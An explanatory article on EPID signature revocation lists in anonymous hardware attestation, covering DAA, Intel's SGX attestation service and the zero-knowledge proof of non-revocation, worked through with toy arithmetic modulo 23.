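# Signature-based revocation lists and the cost of proving non-revocation

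## Anonymous attestation and why revoking a chip is hard

A signature revocation list is a public list that lets an operator block a device from an anonymous authentication scheme without knowing which device it is. Each entry comes from a digital signature that a suspect device once made, and every device must then prove that it made none of the listed signatures before it can authenticate. *Enhanced Privacy ID* (Brickell and Li, 2007), a paper by two Intel researchers, introduced such a list as part of the scheme of the same name (EPID). According to Intel, billions of devices produce EPID signatures, including most of the platforms it has made since 2008.

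EPID is designed for attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about its own identity, configuration or activity and someone else, the verifier, checks it. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a reference model by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues from a major internet standards body, describes some typical uses. A bank's server may refuse to transact with a computer that cannot show it is in a good state. A manufacturer may release a machine-learning model, or the key that decrypts it, only to a device that has attested. The verifier relies on the signature because, as Brickell and Li (2009) point out in *Enhanced Privacy ID*, anyone can write a false report of a machine's hardware and software, but signing it requires a key from genuine hardware.

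### One certificate per chip, one key for all, or a group

The obvious design gives every chip its own key pair. The manufacturer signs a certificate for the chip's public key, the chip sends that certificate with each signature, and the verifier checks both. This is secure as long as the chip protects its secret key. Revocation is simple, because the manufacturer lists the revoked certificate and verifiers reject it. But the chip sends the same certificate every time, so a verifier can link all the attestations it receives from that chip, and two verifiers who compare records can recognize the same chip in both.

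The same difficulty arises with AI chips, the accelerators that train and run large models. An overseer may want proof of what a chip is or what it is doing, while the chip's owner does not want outsiders to track its machines and workloads. Anonymous attestation could satisfy both, as long as the overseer can still exclude a chip whose key has leaked.

At the other extreme, the manufacturer could put the same secret key in every chip, so that no verifier could tell the chips apart. Camenisch (2007) points out in *Direct Anonymous Attestation Explained* that this would never work in practice, because once an attacker extracts the key from a single chip and publishes it, verifiers can no longer distinguish real chips from fakes. Revoking the key would revoke every chip.

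The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small security chip in laptops and other machines. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that specifies it, first had TPMs attest through a Privacy CA, a certification authority that knew the permanent key of every valid TPM. To attest, a TPM generated a fresh key, authenticated it to the Privacy CA with its permanent key, and received a certificate for the fresh key to show the verifier. The Privacy CA could stop a rogue TPM by removing its permanent key from the list of valid keys, or by refusing a TPM that requested suspiciously many certificates. But the Privacy CA had to take part in every transaction and still be as secure as an authority that normally works offline. If it colluded with a verifier, or its records leaked, the verifier could identify each TPM. Camenisch's *Better Privacy for Trusted Computing Platforms* describes this need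 for trust as the more severe problem, since it was unclear who would provide such a service.

*Group Signatures* (Chaum and van Heyst, 1991) had already introduced a type of scheme that needs no go-between at signing time. Each group member holds a different secret signing key, and a single public key verifies all members' signatures. The verifier learns only that some member signed. As *Foundations of Group Signatures* describes the setting, the group manager holds a secret key that extracts the signer's identity from any signature, which is called "opening" the signature.

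A larger group hides its members better, and a group of three would protect them very little. A signature's anonymity set is the group of chips among which nobody can single out the one that made it. Birkholz, Newton and colleagues (2026) warn in *Direct Anonymous Attestation for the Remote Attestation Procedures Architecture* that the group must be large enough to stop the verifier from identifying the chip.

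### The mathematics of an anonymous signature

The schemes below all raise a number to a secret power in a setting where nobody can feasibly recover that power. The setting is called a group of prime order (unrelated to groups of chips). It is a collection of elements, prime in number, in which multiplying any two elements gives an element of the same collection. A toy example is the powers of 2, keeping only the remainder after division by 23: 2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6, 12, 1, and then 2 again. This group has eleven elements. Because eleven is prime, the powers of any element except 1 also run through the whole group, so any of those elements can serve as a base.

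Every EPID signature contains a tag (B, K), where the chip computes K by raising the base B to its secret f. For example, if f is 7 and the arithmetic is modulo 23, then B = 2 gives K = 2^7 mod 23 = 13, and B = 3 gives K = 3^7 mod 23 = 2.

Finding f from B and K is the discrete logarithm problem. In the toy group it takes at most eleven tries. Brickell and Li replace 23 with a prime of 1,632 bits and 11 with a prime of 208 bits, which leaves more than 10^62 candidates for f. A chip that stores f still needs only a few hundred multiplications to compute K.

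Hiding f is not enough for privacy, though. A verifier with the tags (2, 13) and (3, 2) may only want to know whether the same chip made both. To prevent this, the schemes rely on the decisional Diffie-Hellman (DDH) assumption, which says that for random a, b and c, nobody can efficiently distinguish (g, g^a, g^b, g^(ab)) from (g, g^a, g^b, g^c). If the first tag's base is g, its K is g^f, and the second tag's base is some power of g, g^b. The second tag's K is then g^(bf) if the same chip made it, and g to an unrelated power if a different chip did. Deciding whether the same chip made both tags is therefore the DDH problem.

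DDH is an unproven assumption, and it offers no protection against someone who knows f. That person can raise each new base to the power f and compare the result with K.

The chip must also convince the verifier that its tag K equals B^f for a secret f that the issuer has certified, without revealing f. This takes a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else about the secret. The simplest is Schnorr's, which Camenisch describes in detail. In it, the prover knows a secret x, and everyone knows g and y = g^x.

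1. The prover picks a random number r and sends t = g^r.
2. The verifier replies with a random challenge c.
3. The prover sends s = r − cx, reduced modulo the order of the group.
4. The verifier accepts if g^s · y^c equals t.

In the toy group, let x = 7, so that y = 13. If r = 5, then t = 9. A challenge of 3 gives s = 5 − 21 = −16, which is 6 modulo 11, and 2^6 · 13^3 leaves 9, which equals t.

Anyone who could answer two different challenges, c and c′, after sending the same t could compute x from the two responses, s and s′, as (s − s′)/(c′ − c). An impostor who doesn't know x can therefore prepare for at most one challenge, and the chance that the verifier picks it is one in 2^k if the challenge has k bits. The verifier learns nothing about x from s, because the random r masks it. Anyone can fabricate a valid-looking record of the exchange by choosing s and c first and then computing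 t, so an honest verifier's record cannot contain anything useful about x.

To turn the exchange into a signature, the prover computes the challenge by hashing t, the message and other values into a fixed-length digest. Security proofs for this method, called the Fiat-Shamir heuristic, treat the hash as a perfectly random function. The prover can also combine several statements under a single challenge, reusing the same r wherever the same secret occurs to show that one f satisfies them all.

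### Direct Anonymous Attestation and the gap it left

In 2004 Ernie Brickell, Jan Camenisch and Liqun Chen combined these pieces in Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA), which the Trusted Computing Group adopted for version 1.2 of the TPM specification. Camenisch describes DAA as a group signature that nobody can open, with a separate mechanism for detecting rogue chips. The chip chooses its own secret f, and the issuer, the party that admits chips to the group, certifies f without seeing it. To attest, the chip proves in zero knowledge that it holds the issuer's certificate on f. It also reveals a tag (B, K) and proves that it used the same f to make the tag. Revocation uses this tag, and how much the tag can do depends on how B is chosen.

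With a random base, the chip picks a new B for every signature. Under DDH, its signatures are then unlinkable, meaning nobody can tell whether the same chip made two of them. Verifiers can still reject a chip whose secret is known, by raising B to each known rogue f and comparing the result with K. But this check fails if an attacker extracts a secret and keeps it private. Even a verifier who is certain that one signature came from a stolen key cannot recognise the next signature made with it.

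With a named base, B is a hash of the verifier's name. The chip now shows the same K each time it returns to that verifier, so the verifier can block that K without knowing f, or notice a chip that returns too often. But the verifier can also link everything the chip does there. The block doesn't work at other verifiers, because the chip has a different base and a different K at each one, and nobody can match them. Verifiers could limit the linking by changing the base every day, but a block on a particular K would then last only a day.

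In 2004 Camenisch objected that the named base let verifiers link the transactions of "perfectly honest users", which in this respect made DAA worse than the Privacy CA it was meant to improve on. Camenisch proposed splitting each visit into two steps. The chip first shows its fixed-base tag to a party that only counts requests and receives an anonymous one-time certificate, which it then presents to the service. This catches overuse but does little for revocation, because nobody can link a certificate's use to its issue, so evidence of abuse at the service can't be traced to a particular chip.

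DAA had a similar problem. The issuer knew which TPM it had admitted but not that TPM's secret, so it could not revoke the key if it later learned that someone had compromised the TPM.

### What EPID added

EPID keeps the DAA construction and adds ways to revoke. Brickell and Li distinguish four parties. The issuer admits chips to a group and certifies their keys; the chip holds a secret and signs; the verifier asks for attestations and checks them. The revocation manager decides what goes on the revocation lists and signs them. One organisation can be both issuer and revocation manager, and in the 2009 article the issuer does both jobs. The 2007 scheme has three lists:

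- The private-key revocation list needs the secret f itself, and verifiers check it without the chip's help.
- The signature revocation list needs only a signature by the suspect chip, from which the manager takes the tag (B, K), but every chip that attests must then prove that its own secret did not make that tag.
- The issuer-based list needs the value K that the chip gave the issuer on joining, computed from f and a base derived from the issuer's name, and it too requires a proof from every chip.

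Putting a chip's f on the private-key list lets anyone pick out all the signatures that the chip ever made. Brickell and Li say that they intended this in *Enhanced Privacy ID from Bilinear Pairing for Hardware Authentication and Attestation*, which presents their 2010 version of the scheme. That version replaces the RSA arithmetic of 2007 with elliptic curves and a pairing, a function that maps one element from each of two groups to an element of a third so that exponents multiply. This makes keys and signatures much shorter. The 2010 version also drops the issuer-based list and keeps the other two.

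Brickell and Li explain the need for the signature list with an example of piracy. A server gives content keys, which unlock protected media, to any device that attests with a valid EPID signature. An attacker extracts the EPID secret from one device and uses it to obtain a content key. If the attacker then published the EPID secret, the revocation manager could put it on the private-key list. A careful attacker instead builds the content key into ripper software, a program that copies protected media, and releases the program. Investigators find the ripper, extract the content key and trace it to the signature used to obtain it. They believe a stolen secret produced that signature, but recovering the secret from it would require solving a discrete logarithm. Under DAA with random bases, they could not revoke the stolen secret. Under EPID, the manager puts the signature's tag on the signature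 list, and the attacker can no longer use the secret to attest to any verifier that uses the updated list.

Revocation does not address content keys issued before anyone noticed the theft. With random bases, the attacker could have used the one stolen secret to collect many of these keys, and investigators who find one cannot identify the rest. Brickell and Li's 2009 article proposes making a chip's requests for content keys linkable to each other, but not to anything else the chip does, so that the server issues only one key per chip.

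Brickell and Li concede that the method "seems expensive" but argue that revocation will be rare. A stolen or resold computer is still genuine, so an entry is needed only when someone extracts a key, which should require a physical attack on the hardware. They expected revocation to be rare but had not measured it, and their reasoning is specific to hardware. In 2007 they had also proposed EPID for driving licences, where every lost card could add an entry.

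On April 2, 2025, Intel shut down the EPID-based attestation service for SGX, its technology for running code in protected memory. Its more recent products support only attestation with ECDSA, a conventional signature scheme. EPID is still a standard reference for the revocation problem. In a March 2026 draft, Birkholz and colleagues write that the anonymity of DAA "makes revocation difficult" and name two well-known solutions: a check against known rogue keys and EPID's proof against a signature revocation list. The draft expired that September, during the working group's final round of review.

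### The case against an opening key

An ordinary group signature would have made the ripper case easy. The manager could open the signature, identify the chip that made it and revoke that chip, without requiring other chips to prove anything. Brickell and Li considered this approach but rejected it because a manager who can open one signature can open all of them, at any time, without the owners of the traced devices ever finding out.

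Before signing, an EPID chip goes through the signature revocation list, raises each listed base to its own secret f and compares the result with the listed K. A match shows that the chip has been revoked, and it can decline to sign. If none matches, Brickell and Li argue, the owner can be sure that nobody can trace the chip, not even the issuer or the revocation manager.

The assurance is a little weaker in practice than this suggests, because the chip does the checking. Brickell and Li acknowledge in their slides *Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID)* that users of an identity card would not know of a match unless the card told them, and that a policy built into the card determines when it does so. The slides also compare EPID with its alternatives, roughly as follows.

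| Scheme | Can a verifier link a chip's signatures? | Can anyone identify the signer? | Can a signature alone get its maker revoked? | Can the chip's owner audit revocation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate per chip | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Group signature | No | Yes, the manager | Yes | No |
| DAA, random base | No | No | No | No |
| DAA, named base | Yes | No | Yes, at that verifier only | No |
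| EPID, random base | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The slides list DAA with a named base as able to revoke the maker of a signature, without qualification; the 2007 paper limits this to a single verifier. EPID also allows named bases, and a chip that uses one is as linkable at that verifier as it would be under DAA. With random bases, EPID signatures are unlinkable, and a chip can still be revoked from a signature alone. Because EPID does this without an opening key, even chips that nobody suspects must prove, each time they attest, that they made none of the signatures on the list.

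## From a suspicious signature to a list entry

An entry on the signature revocation list begins when a verifier suspects that a signature came from a stolen key. The verifier needs evidence beyond the signature itself, because a thief who signs with a genuine secret f produces a valid signature. In the 2007 scheme by Brickell and Li, the verifier sends the revocation manager the signature along with what they call physical evidence. In the piracy example, this would be the ripper program, the content key inside it and the server's record of which signature obtained that key.

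Brickell and Li do not say how much evidence is enough. Their security proof ignores evidence and assumes that anyone holding a chip's signature can revoke that chip. This makes the anonymity result stronger, since it holds even if the manager accepts every report. But an honest chip can still lose its ability to attest if a careless manager lists one of its signatures.

Intel's *In-Depth Explanation of Revocation*, part of the documentation for its EPID software kit, gives two possible reasons for listing a signature. The signature may accompany behaviour suggesting that someone has compromised the chip, or the chip may keep producing the same signature for the same message. A working chip picks a new random base each time, so its signatures should never repeat.

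A verifier may distrust a chip, for example after a complaint about a customer, but have no case to put to the issuer. Intel's software lets it keep its own blacklist. This works only with named bases, where the verifier can look for the same K and the chip has nothing extra to prove. Both sides must use the same name. In Intel's *Signing and Verification Tutorial*, a signature made under one name fails as invalid when the verifier checks it under another.

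### What the manager checks and publishes

After weighing the evidence, the manager checks the part of the signature proving that the tag (B, K) was made with a certified secret. Without this check, a malicious verifier could get an invented tag onto the list. The manager need not check any non-revocation proofs that came with the signature.

In the 2010 version, Brickell and Li also have the manager test the signature against the private-key list. Intel's software documentation prescribes the same test. If the signature was made with a key already on the private-key list, verifiers will reject that key anyway, so adding the signature to the signature list would only slow signing for everyone.

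The manager then copies only B and K from the signature to the list. For the toy chip with f = 7, a signature with base 2 yields the entry (2, 13). Intel's *SigRlEntry Struct Reference* (2016) defines an entry as just these two elements, with no field for a date, a reason or the name of the verifier who complained. An owner who finds that their chip matches an entry therefore cannot learn from the list why it was revoked.

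Finally, the manager signs the list with its own key and publishes it. Anyone can check that the list comes from the manager, but not that the manager had good grounds for each entry, or even that the entry came from a real signature. Where people do not fully trust the manager, Brickell and Li propose that it also publish the complete signature for each entry, so that verifiers can check it themselves. With Intel's two-element entries, the manager would have to publish those signatures separately.

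The manager still doesn't know which chip it has revoked. It also can't tell whether two entries came from the same chip, since EPID signatures with random bases are unlinkable. If an attacker uses one stolen secret ten times and investigators trace all ten signatures, the manager may list all ten without realising that one would have been enough.

The manager can remove such duplicates only if the secret, f, is discovered. Intel's documentation says the issuer should then add f to the private-key list and delete every signature entry produced with f. In the toy example, an issuer that learns f = 7 raises 2 to the seventh power, gets 13 and deletes (2, 13).

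### How a chip answers the list

When a chip asks to attest, the verifier sends it a message to sign, a nonce (a fresh random number), and the signature revocation list. The nonce stops anyone from passing off an old signature as a new one. The private-key list stays with the verifier.

The chip checks the manager's signature on the list, so a verifier cannot substitute a list of its own. The chip then tests its secret f against each entry. Given the entry (2, 13), the chip with f = 7 finds a match and aborts, while a chip with f = 4 gets 2^4 = 16, which does not match 13, and continues.

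In Brickell and Li's 2007 model, a verifier cannot distinguish a revoked chip that aborts at this point from an outsider who never had a valid key. It doesn't need to, because it refuses service in both cases.

This self-test helps the owner but does not stop an attacker who has extracted f, because the attacker can run software that skips it. The non-revocation proof protects the verifier, who requires one for every entry. Nobody can produce this proof for an entry made with their own f. In the 2010 scheme, the verifier returns "revoked" if any of these proofs fails or if the signer's key is on the private-key list.

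A chip that finds no match sends a basic signature and the proofs. In the 2007 scheme, the challenge for the non-revocation proof comes from a hash that covers the message, the nonce and the entire signature revocation list.

### Old signatures and newer lists

Because the hash covers the list, a verifier must check the signature against the exact list that the chip used. Suppose a chip signs against a list of 40 entries, and the manager adds a 41st the next day. The signature contains no proof about the new entry, and the verifier cannot construct one without f, so the chip must sign again against the new list.

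Brickell and Li wrote in 2010 that this is not an issue in practice, because the verifier sends the latest list with each challenge. That is reasonable when the verifier acts at once, for instance by releasing a content key. Sending the latest list helps less if someone stores attestations as records and wants to know a year later which came from chips the manager has since revoked.

The private-key list has no such limit, and a verifier can apply any version of it to any signature. Suppose a verifier has kept an old signature with the tag (3, 2). If f = 7 later appears on the private-key list, the verifier raises 3 to the seventh power, gets 2 and knows that the revoked key made the signature.

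For the same reason, signature revocation does not let others identify a chip's earlier signatures, as private-key revocation does. Someone who sees (2, 13) on the signature list and has kept the tag (3, 2) would have to solve the DDH problem to decide whether the same chip made both. So if the manager lists an honest chip by mistake, its earlier attestations stay private. But investigators also cannot use the entry to find out what else a thief signed with a stolen key.

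### Stale lists

Brickell and Li make the verifier responsible for obtaining the latest list. A chip can also fetch the list directly from the manager, but the scheme does not require it to. If the verifier sends an old list, a chip that the manager has revoked since then can truthfully prove that it made none of the listed signatures, and the verifier accepts it.

The manager's signature on the list does not prevent this, since last month's list also has a valid signature. The security proof does not cover the problem either, because Brickell and Li assume that everyone always has an up-to-date list and explicitly leave out cases where the chip and the verifier have different versions. In practice, a new entry takes effect at a verifier only when that verifier updates its list, and an attacker with a revoked key can look for verifiers that update rarely.

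Intel's software handles part of this with version numbers. In Intel's EPID 1.1 format, a signature revocation list contains a group identifier, a version number, the number of entries and the entries themselves. According to Intel's *EpidSignature Struct Reference*, an EPID 2.0 signature contains the basic signature, the list's version number, the number of entries and one non-revocation proof per entry. A verifier can therefore see which version of the list a chip used before checking any proofs.

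Intel advises verifiers to download the lists periodically and compare version numbers. The comparison lets a verifier notice if someone gives it a list older than the one it has, but does not help a verifier that never asks for a newer list.

### The order of checks in Intel's software

In Intel's software kit, the issuer also does the revocation manager's job. Intel describes the issuer as creating and maintaining both the signature list and the private-key list. The kit adds a group revocation list, which the issuer can use to revoke a group's public key and thereby every chip in the group.

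A verifier first checks the signature against the group's public key, and consults the revocation lists only if a member of the group made it. It then checks the lists in this order:

1. The group revocation list. If the group is on it, the verifier stops and reports this.
2. The private-key revocation list. If the signer's key is on it, the verifier does not go on to the signature list.
3. The signature revocation list.
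4. The verifier's own blacklist, if it keeps one.

Intel expected group revocation to be rare. Its documentation suggests possible reasons for it, including a manufacturing defect, a leaked issuing key and a critical vulnerability in the chips' implementation. Another is that proofs for the signature list have come to require so much computation that the issuer wants to move the chips to a replacement group.

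### The attestation service for SGX

Intel ran these checks on a large scale in its attestation service for SGX. The protected areas of memory in SGX are called enclaves, and one enclave supplied by Intel, the quoting enclave, signs attestations with the machine's EPID key. Intel calls a signed attestation a quote. A company that wanted to check a machine, the service provider, went through three steps:

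1. The provider learned the machine's group number from the machine and asked Intel for that group's signature revocation list.
2. It passed the list to the machine, whose quoting enclave produced a quote with the non-revocation proofs.
3. It forwarded the quote to Intel, which checked it against the group, private-key and signature lists and returned a signed report.

Providers could not do the last step themselves. *OPERA* (Chen, Zhang and Lai, 2019) explains that the quoting enclave encrypted each quote with Intel's public key, so only Intel could read and verify it. Intel was therefore the issuer, the revocation manager and the signature checker. Like the Privacy CA, it took part in every attestation, but it could not tell which machine in a group had made a given signature.

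Chen and colleagues report that Intel put all machines with the same processor type and trusted computing base (TCB) version in one group. The TCB is the hardware, firmware and software on which SGX's security depends. Citing Intel's documentation, they say each group contained millions of machines.

Intel's documentation for the last version of the service lists the possible results of a check. The most relevant ones are:

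| Result code | Meaning | What the provider should do |
|---|---|---|
| OK | The signature is valid and the machine is up to date | Accept the platform |
| SIGNATURE_INVALID | The signature fails the basic check | Reject the quote |
| GROUP_REVOKED | Intel has revoked the whole group; the report includes a reason code | Reject the quote |
| KEY_REVOKED | The signing key is on the private-key list | Reject the quote |
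| SIGNATURE_REVOKED | Intel has revoked the signing key through one of its signatures | Reject the quote |
| SIGRL_VERSION_MISMATCH | The machine did not use the newest signature list | Fetch the new list and ask the machine to sign again |
| GROUP_OUT_OF_DATE | The signature is valid, but the machine's TCB is outdated | Decide whether to trust it |

Intel told providers they could keep a copy of a group's list and use it until the service returned SIGRL_VERSION_MISMATCH. Under the 2007 scheme, a verifier with an old list would accept chips the manager had since revoked, whereas in Intel's service an old list made the check fail for every machine in the group, including honest ones, until the provider fetched the new version. If a machine repeatedly failed to supply a quote matching the newest list, Intel advised the provider not to trust it.

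A customer asked Intel whether a provider could skip the list, since the function that produces a quote also accepts an empty value in its place. Intel's *What Is the Purpose of Retrieving the Signature Revocation List (SigRL)* explains that this works only for a group with no revoked machines. In any other group, even a valid machine fails if it signs with an empty list or receives an altered one.

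Chen and colleagues wanted providers to verify attestations without contacting Intel each time, so they needed another way to keep revocation lists fresh. In OPERA, an enclave issues its own EPID keys and produces a certificate containing hashes of its private-key and signature revocation lists. The certificate expires after a short period, such as a day, and the enclave must attest to Intel again to get a new one. This limits how long a provider can rely on an old list.

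Expiry dates alone were not enough, because Intel's reports contained a time but the quotes that machines sent to Intel did not. The operator of an OPERA server could therefore resubmit an old quote, which attested to old lists, and receive a report with a new date. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues include in the certificate a timestamp that the enclave verifies, and require the time in Intel's report to fall in the same interval.

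### The public record of revocations

There seems to be no public record of how long Intel's signature lists were, although any registered provider could have downloaded lists and counted the entries while the service was running. The sample list in the service's documentation decodes to version 1 with zero entries, but it is only an illustration. In a support article last reviewed in January 2022, Intel told a customer who had requested a group's list and received an empty response that no list existed for that group. At least one group therefore had no signature entries at that time, but this is little evidence about the others.

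It is also unclear whether Intel ever used a signature entry against a published key extraction. In 2018, *Foreshadow* described a software-only attack that extracted cryptographic keys from Intel's own enclaves and used them to forge attestation responses. The paper reported that the extracted attestation keys affected millions of devices. In an anonymous scheme, a single stolen key can vouch for any number of fake machines, and the forgeries look like signatures from any other group member.

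More is known about Intel's response to SGAxe, a 2020 attack that also exposed attestation keys. The researchers who developed it warned that it made SGX useless for protecting media, the use in Brickell and Li's piracy example. According to The Hacker News (2020), Intel said it would carry out a TCB recovery that would invalidate all previously signed attestation keys. Intel describes TCB recovery as a way for verifiers to check whether a machine has the updates for known vulnerabilities.

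Chen and colleagues describe Intel assigning machines to groups by TCB version, which suggests that an updated machine would join a different group and receive a new EPID key. This amounts to re-keying the machine, and no entries on the old group's signature list would carry over. Keys stolen before the update would still belong to the old group.

"Invalidate" may overstate what happened to the old keys, though. Intel returned GROUP_OUT_OF_DATE for an outdated TCB and left the decision to the provider, so a lenient provider could keep accepting signatures from the old group. Version 5 of the service's interface also let providers choose between early and standard access to a recovery's new evaluation data, so two providers could temporarily receive different results for the same machine.

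Signature entries would have been a poor response to either attack. An entry blocks one key, and only after someone has noticed a suspicious signature made with it. If a flaw lets attackers extract keys from every unpatched machine, they may hold many keys that they have not yet used to make such a signature. Intel's guidance lists a critical vulnerability as a reason for revoking a group. The signature list is better suited to the case Brickell and Li had in mind, in which an attacker breaks a single device and keeps its key secret.

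In November 2025, seven months after discontinuing its EPID attestation service, Intel had to deal with a stolen key in the ECDSA-based system that replaced it. The researchers behind the TEE.fail attack had built a bot that used a genuine SGX key to produce fake attestations. Intel responded by updating its certificate revocation lists, and no other machine had to prove anything. It asked verifiers to make sure that their copies dated from after 2 p.m. Pacific time on November 9. Intel warned that the fakes would still pass in the sample verification tool that came with the bot, because the tool used a stored copy of the old list.

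## Proving that a chip did not make a listed signature

A verifier checking a new signature against entry i of the list has two tags, (B, K) from the signature and (Bi, Ki) from the entry. The signing chip computed K as B^f, where f is its secret. Some chip, possibly the same one, computed Ki by raising Bi to its own secret, fi. The verifier needs to know that f and fi differ, but finding out alone would mean solving the DDH problem. The signing chip therefore has to prove that it knows a number f for which B^f equals K and Bi^f does not equal Ki.

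The first half is easy to prove, since Schnorr's proof and its relatives show that equations hold. The second half is a claim that an equation does not hold. To prove it, the chip reveals a value from which the verifier can see directly that the two sides differ, then uses ordinary equations to prove that it computed this value correctly.

The examples below use the eleven-element group modulo 23. The list contains the entry (4, 12), which a chip with secret f = 5 made by computing 4^5 mod 23 = 12. An honest chip has secret f = 3, and its new signature contains the tag (2, 8).

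### Why the chip cannot simply send its answer

The chip can most simply reveal Bi^f. The honest chip computes 4^3 = 18 and sends it, with a proof that the exponent taking 4 to 18 also takes 2 to 8. The verifier sees that 18 is not 12 and accepts. A chip with secret 5 would have to send 12.

This answer is convincing, but it destroys anonymity. *Lattice EPID with Efficient Revocation* (Jeudy and Sanders, 2026) explains that Bi^f is the same in every signature the chip makes while that entry is on the list. The honest chip sends 18 today and 18 again next month, so anyone who collects signatures can group them by this value. This works even if the lists differ, as long as they share one entry.

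The entry is in effect a named base. It is worse than one in DAA because every verifier using the manager's list sends the same Bi, so they can all compare the answers they receive, and one revocation would make every unrevoked chip in the group traceable.

### Masking the answer

The 2007 protocol by Brickell and Li hides the answer behind a fresh random number. For each entry:

1. The chip picks a random x and computes U = Bi^x, V = Ki^x and W = U^f.
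2. It sends U, V and W to the verifier.
3. It proves that they are well formed, meaning that the same x takes Bi to U and Ki to V, and that the same f takes U to W and B to K.
4. The verifier checks this proof and checks that V and W differ.

U is Bi^x, a disguised version of the listed base Bi. V is what the maker of the listed signature would get by raising U to its secret fi, which is Bi^(x·fi). W is what this chip gets by raising U to its own secret f, which is Bi^(x·f). In a group of prime order, V and W can be equal only if f = fi or x = 0. A chip can't cheat by choosing x = 0, because U, V and W would then all equal 1 and the verifier would reject them.

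With x = 2, the two chips get the following values:

| | Honest chip, f = 3 | Revoked chip, f = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| U = 4^2 | 16 | 16 |
| V = 12^2 | 6 | 6 |
| W = U^f | 16^3 = 2 | 16^5 = 6 |
| Are V and W different? | Yes, the chip passes | No, the chip fails |

For its next signature the honest chip might pick x = 4, which gives U = 3, V = 13 and W = 4. None of these repeats a value from the first signature. To link the two signatures, a verifier would have to notice that the same exponent takes 16 to 2 and 3 to 4. In the toy group the verifier can find that exponent, 3, in a few tries, but in a full-size group this is the DDH problem again.

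The protection depends on the chip using a new x each time. If a faulty random number generator produced x = 2 for every signature, the chip would send W = 2 whenever it processed this entry, making it as traceable as if it sent 18.

If a revoked chip ran the protocol, the verifier would also learn that the chip had made the listed signature. The self-test before signing prevents this.

### Proving that the three values are well formed

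Without step 3, the revoked chip could cheat in two ways. It could compute W with a made-up secret, for instance 3, and send W = 2 instead of 6. Or it could use different values of x for U and V, sending U = 4^2 = 16 but V = 12^4 = 13, which differs from W = 6.

The proof in step 3 prevents both. It follows the same pattern as Schnorr's proof, but covers two secrets and four equations:

1. Commitment: the chip picks random numbers r1 and r2 and sends Bi^r1, Ki^r1, U^r2 and B^r2.
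2. Challenge: the verifier replies with a random number c.
3. Response: the chip sends s1 = r1 + c·x and s2 = r2 + c·f, both reduced modulo the order of the group.
4. Check: the verifier raises Bi and Ki to the power s1, and U and B to the power s2. Each result must equal the matching commitment multiplied by U^c, V^c, W^c or K^c respectively.

Suppose the honest chip picks r1 = 9 and r2 = 7. Its commitments are 13, 4, 18 and 13. If the challenge is 4, the responses are 9 + 4·2 = 17, which is 6 modulo 11, and 7 + 4·3 = 19, which is 8. The verifier's four checks then come out as follows:

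| Values connected | Base raised to the response | Commitment times the value raised to c |
|---|---|---|
| Bi and U, through x | 4^6 = 2 | 13 · 16^4 = 2 |
| Ki and V, through x | 12^6 = 9 | 4 · 6^4 = 9 |
| U and W, through f | 16^8 = 12 | 18 · 2^4 = 12 |
| B and K, through f | 2^8 = 3 | 13 · 8^4 = 3 |

The chip gives only one response for each pair of equations, so it cannot use different exponents within a pair. Suppose the revoked chip, whose own tag is (2, 9), sends the false W = 2. Let r2 = 7 and c = 4. Since 2 is 16^3, the third equation requires the response 7 + 4·3 = 19, which is 8 modulo 11. The fourth requires 7 + 4·5 = 27, which is 5 modulo 11, so no single response satisfies both.

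The revoked chip can now pass only by guessing the challenge in advance, which works one time in eleven in the toy group and less than once in 10^62 tries in the full-size group.

### Why a revoked key cannot pass

Brickell and Li's soundness argument shows that anyone who can reliably pass must know a secret for which the claim is true. As in Schnorr's proof, answers to two challenges for the same commitments reveal the secrets. If the chip also answers a second challenge, c′, with responses s1′ and s2′, the exponents are x = (s1 − s1′)/(c − c′) and f = (s2 − s2′)/(c − c′).

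In the example, challenge 4 produced the responses 6 and 8, and challenge 3 would have produced 4 and 5. The responses differ by 2 and 3. Dividing these by the difference between the challenges, 4 − 3 = 1, gives x = 2 and f = 3, the chip's actual numbers.

The extracted numbers satisfy all four equations, so W is Bi^(x·f) and V is Ki^x. The verifier has checked that V and W differ, so their x-th roots, Ki and Bi^f, differ too. These roots can be taken in a group of prime order when x is not 0. The same f also satisfies B^f = K. If K and Ki came from the same secret, no such f would exist, so a revoked key could answer at most one challenge for any given commitments.

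The calculation also shows why the chip must never reuse r2. If it answered two different challenges with the same r2, anyone who saw both responses could compute f.

The argument relies partly on checking that the tag in the non-revocation proof is the one in the basic signature, where the chip proves that the issuer certified f. Without this check, a thief could make the basic signature with a revoked key, then invent a second, uncertified secret and truthfully prove that it made none of the listed tags. In the 2007 scheme, the verifier compares the tags in the different parts of the signature.

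The verifier must also check that U, V and W belong to the prime-order group. Without this check, the revoked chip with W = 6 could send −6 instead, which is 17 modulo 23, so that V and W differ. For any even challenge c, 17^c equals 6^c, so the chip's genuine responses would still satisfy all four equations. The chip would therefore pass half the time. The membership check rejects 17 because it is not among the group's eleven elements.

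B must not be 1 either. Every power of 1 is 1, so the tag (1, 1) fits any secret, and a revoked chip could use one secret in its basic signature and another in its non-revocation proof. Brickell and Li's listed verification steps only require B to be in the group, which includes 1. A verifier with at least one key on its private-key list would still reject the tag, since it matches every key there, but a verifier with an empty list would not. Implementations should therefore reject B = 1 explicitly.

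### Replacing the challenge with a hash

In an EPID signature, the Fiat-Shamir hash replaces the verifier's challenge. It covers the message, the nonce, the list, the tag, the commitments and all the U, V and W values. The chip has to fix its commitments before it can learn c, and changing any of them produces a new, unpredictable c. A revoked chip can try as many sets of commitments as it likes, but each try has only the tiny chance of success described above.

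The signature does not need to include the commitments, because the verifier can work them out from the responses. For the first equation, it divides Bi^s1 by U^c. In the example, this gives 4^6 / 16^4 = 2/9 = 13 modulo 23, which is the commitment the chip started with. The verifier recovers the others in the same way, hashes everything and accepts if the result equals the c in the signature.

When the list has several entries, the chip picks a separate x for each but uses the same r2 and the same challenge for all of them. The signature contains U, V, W and one response for each entry, plus a single challenge and a single response for f. Because the response for f has to satisfy the equations for every entry, it shows that the same secret f differs from all the listed ones.

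### What the three values give away

The proof hides f well enough for EPID under certain conditions, but Brickell and Li acknowledge that the protocol is not zero-knowledge in general. Someone who has U, V and W but not f can still easily fabricate a record by choosing the challenge and responses first.

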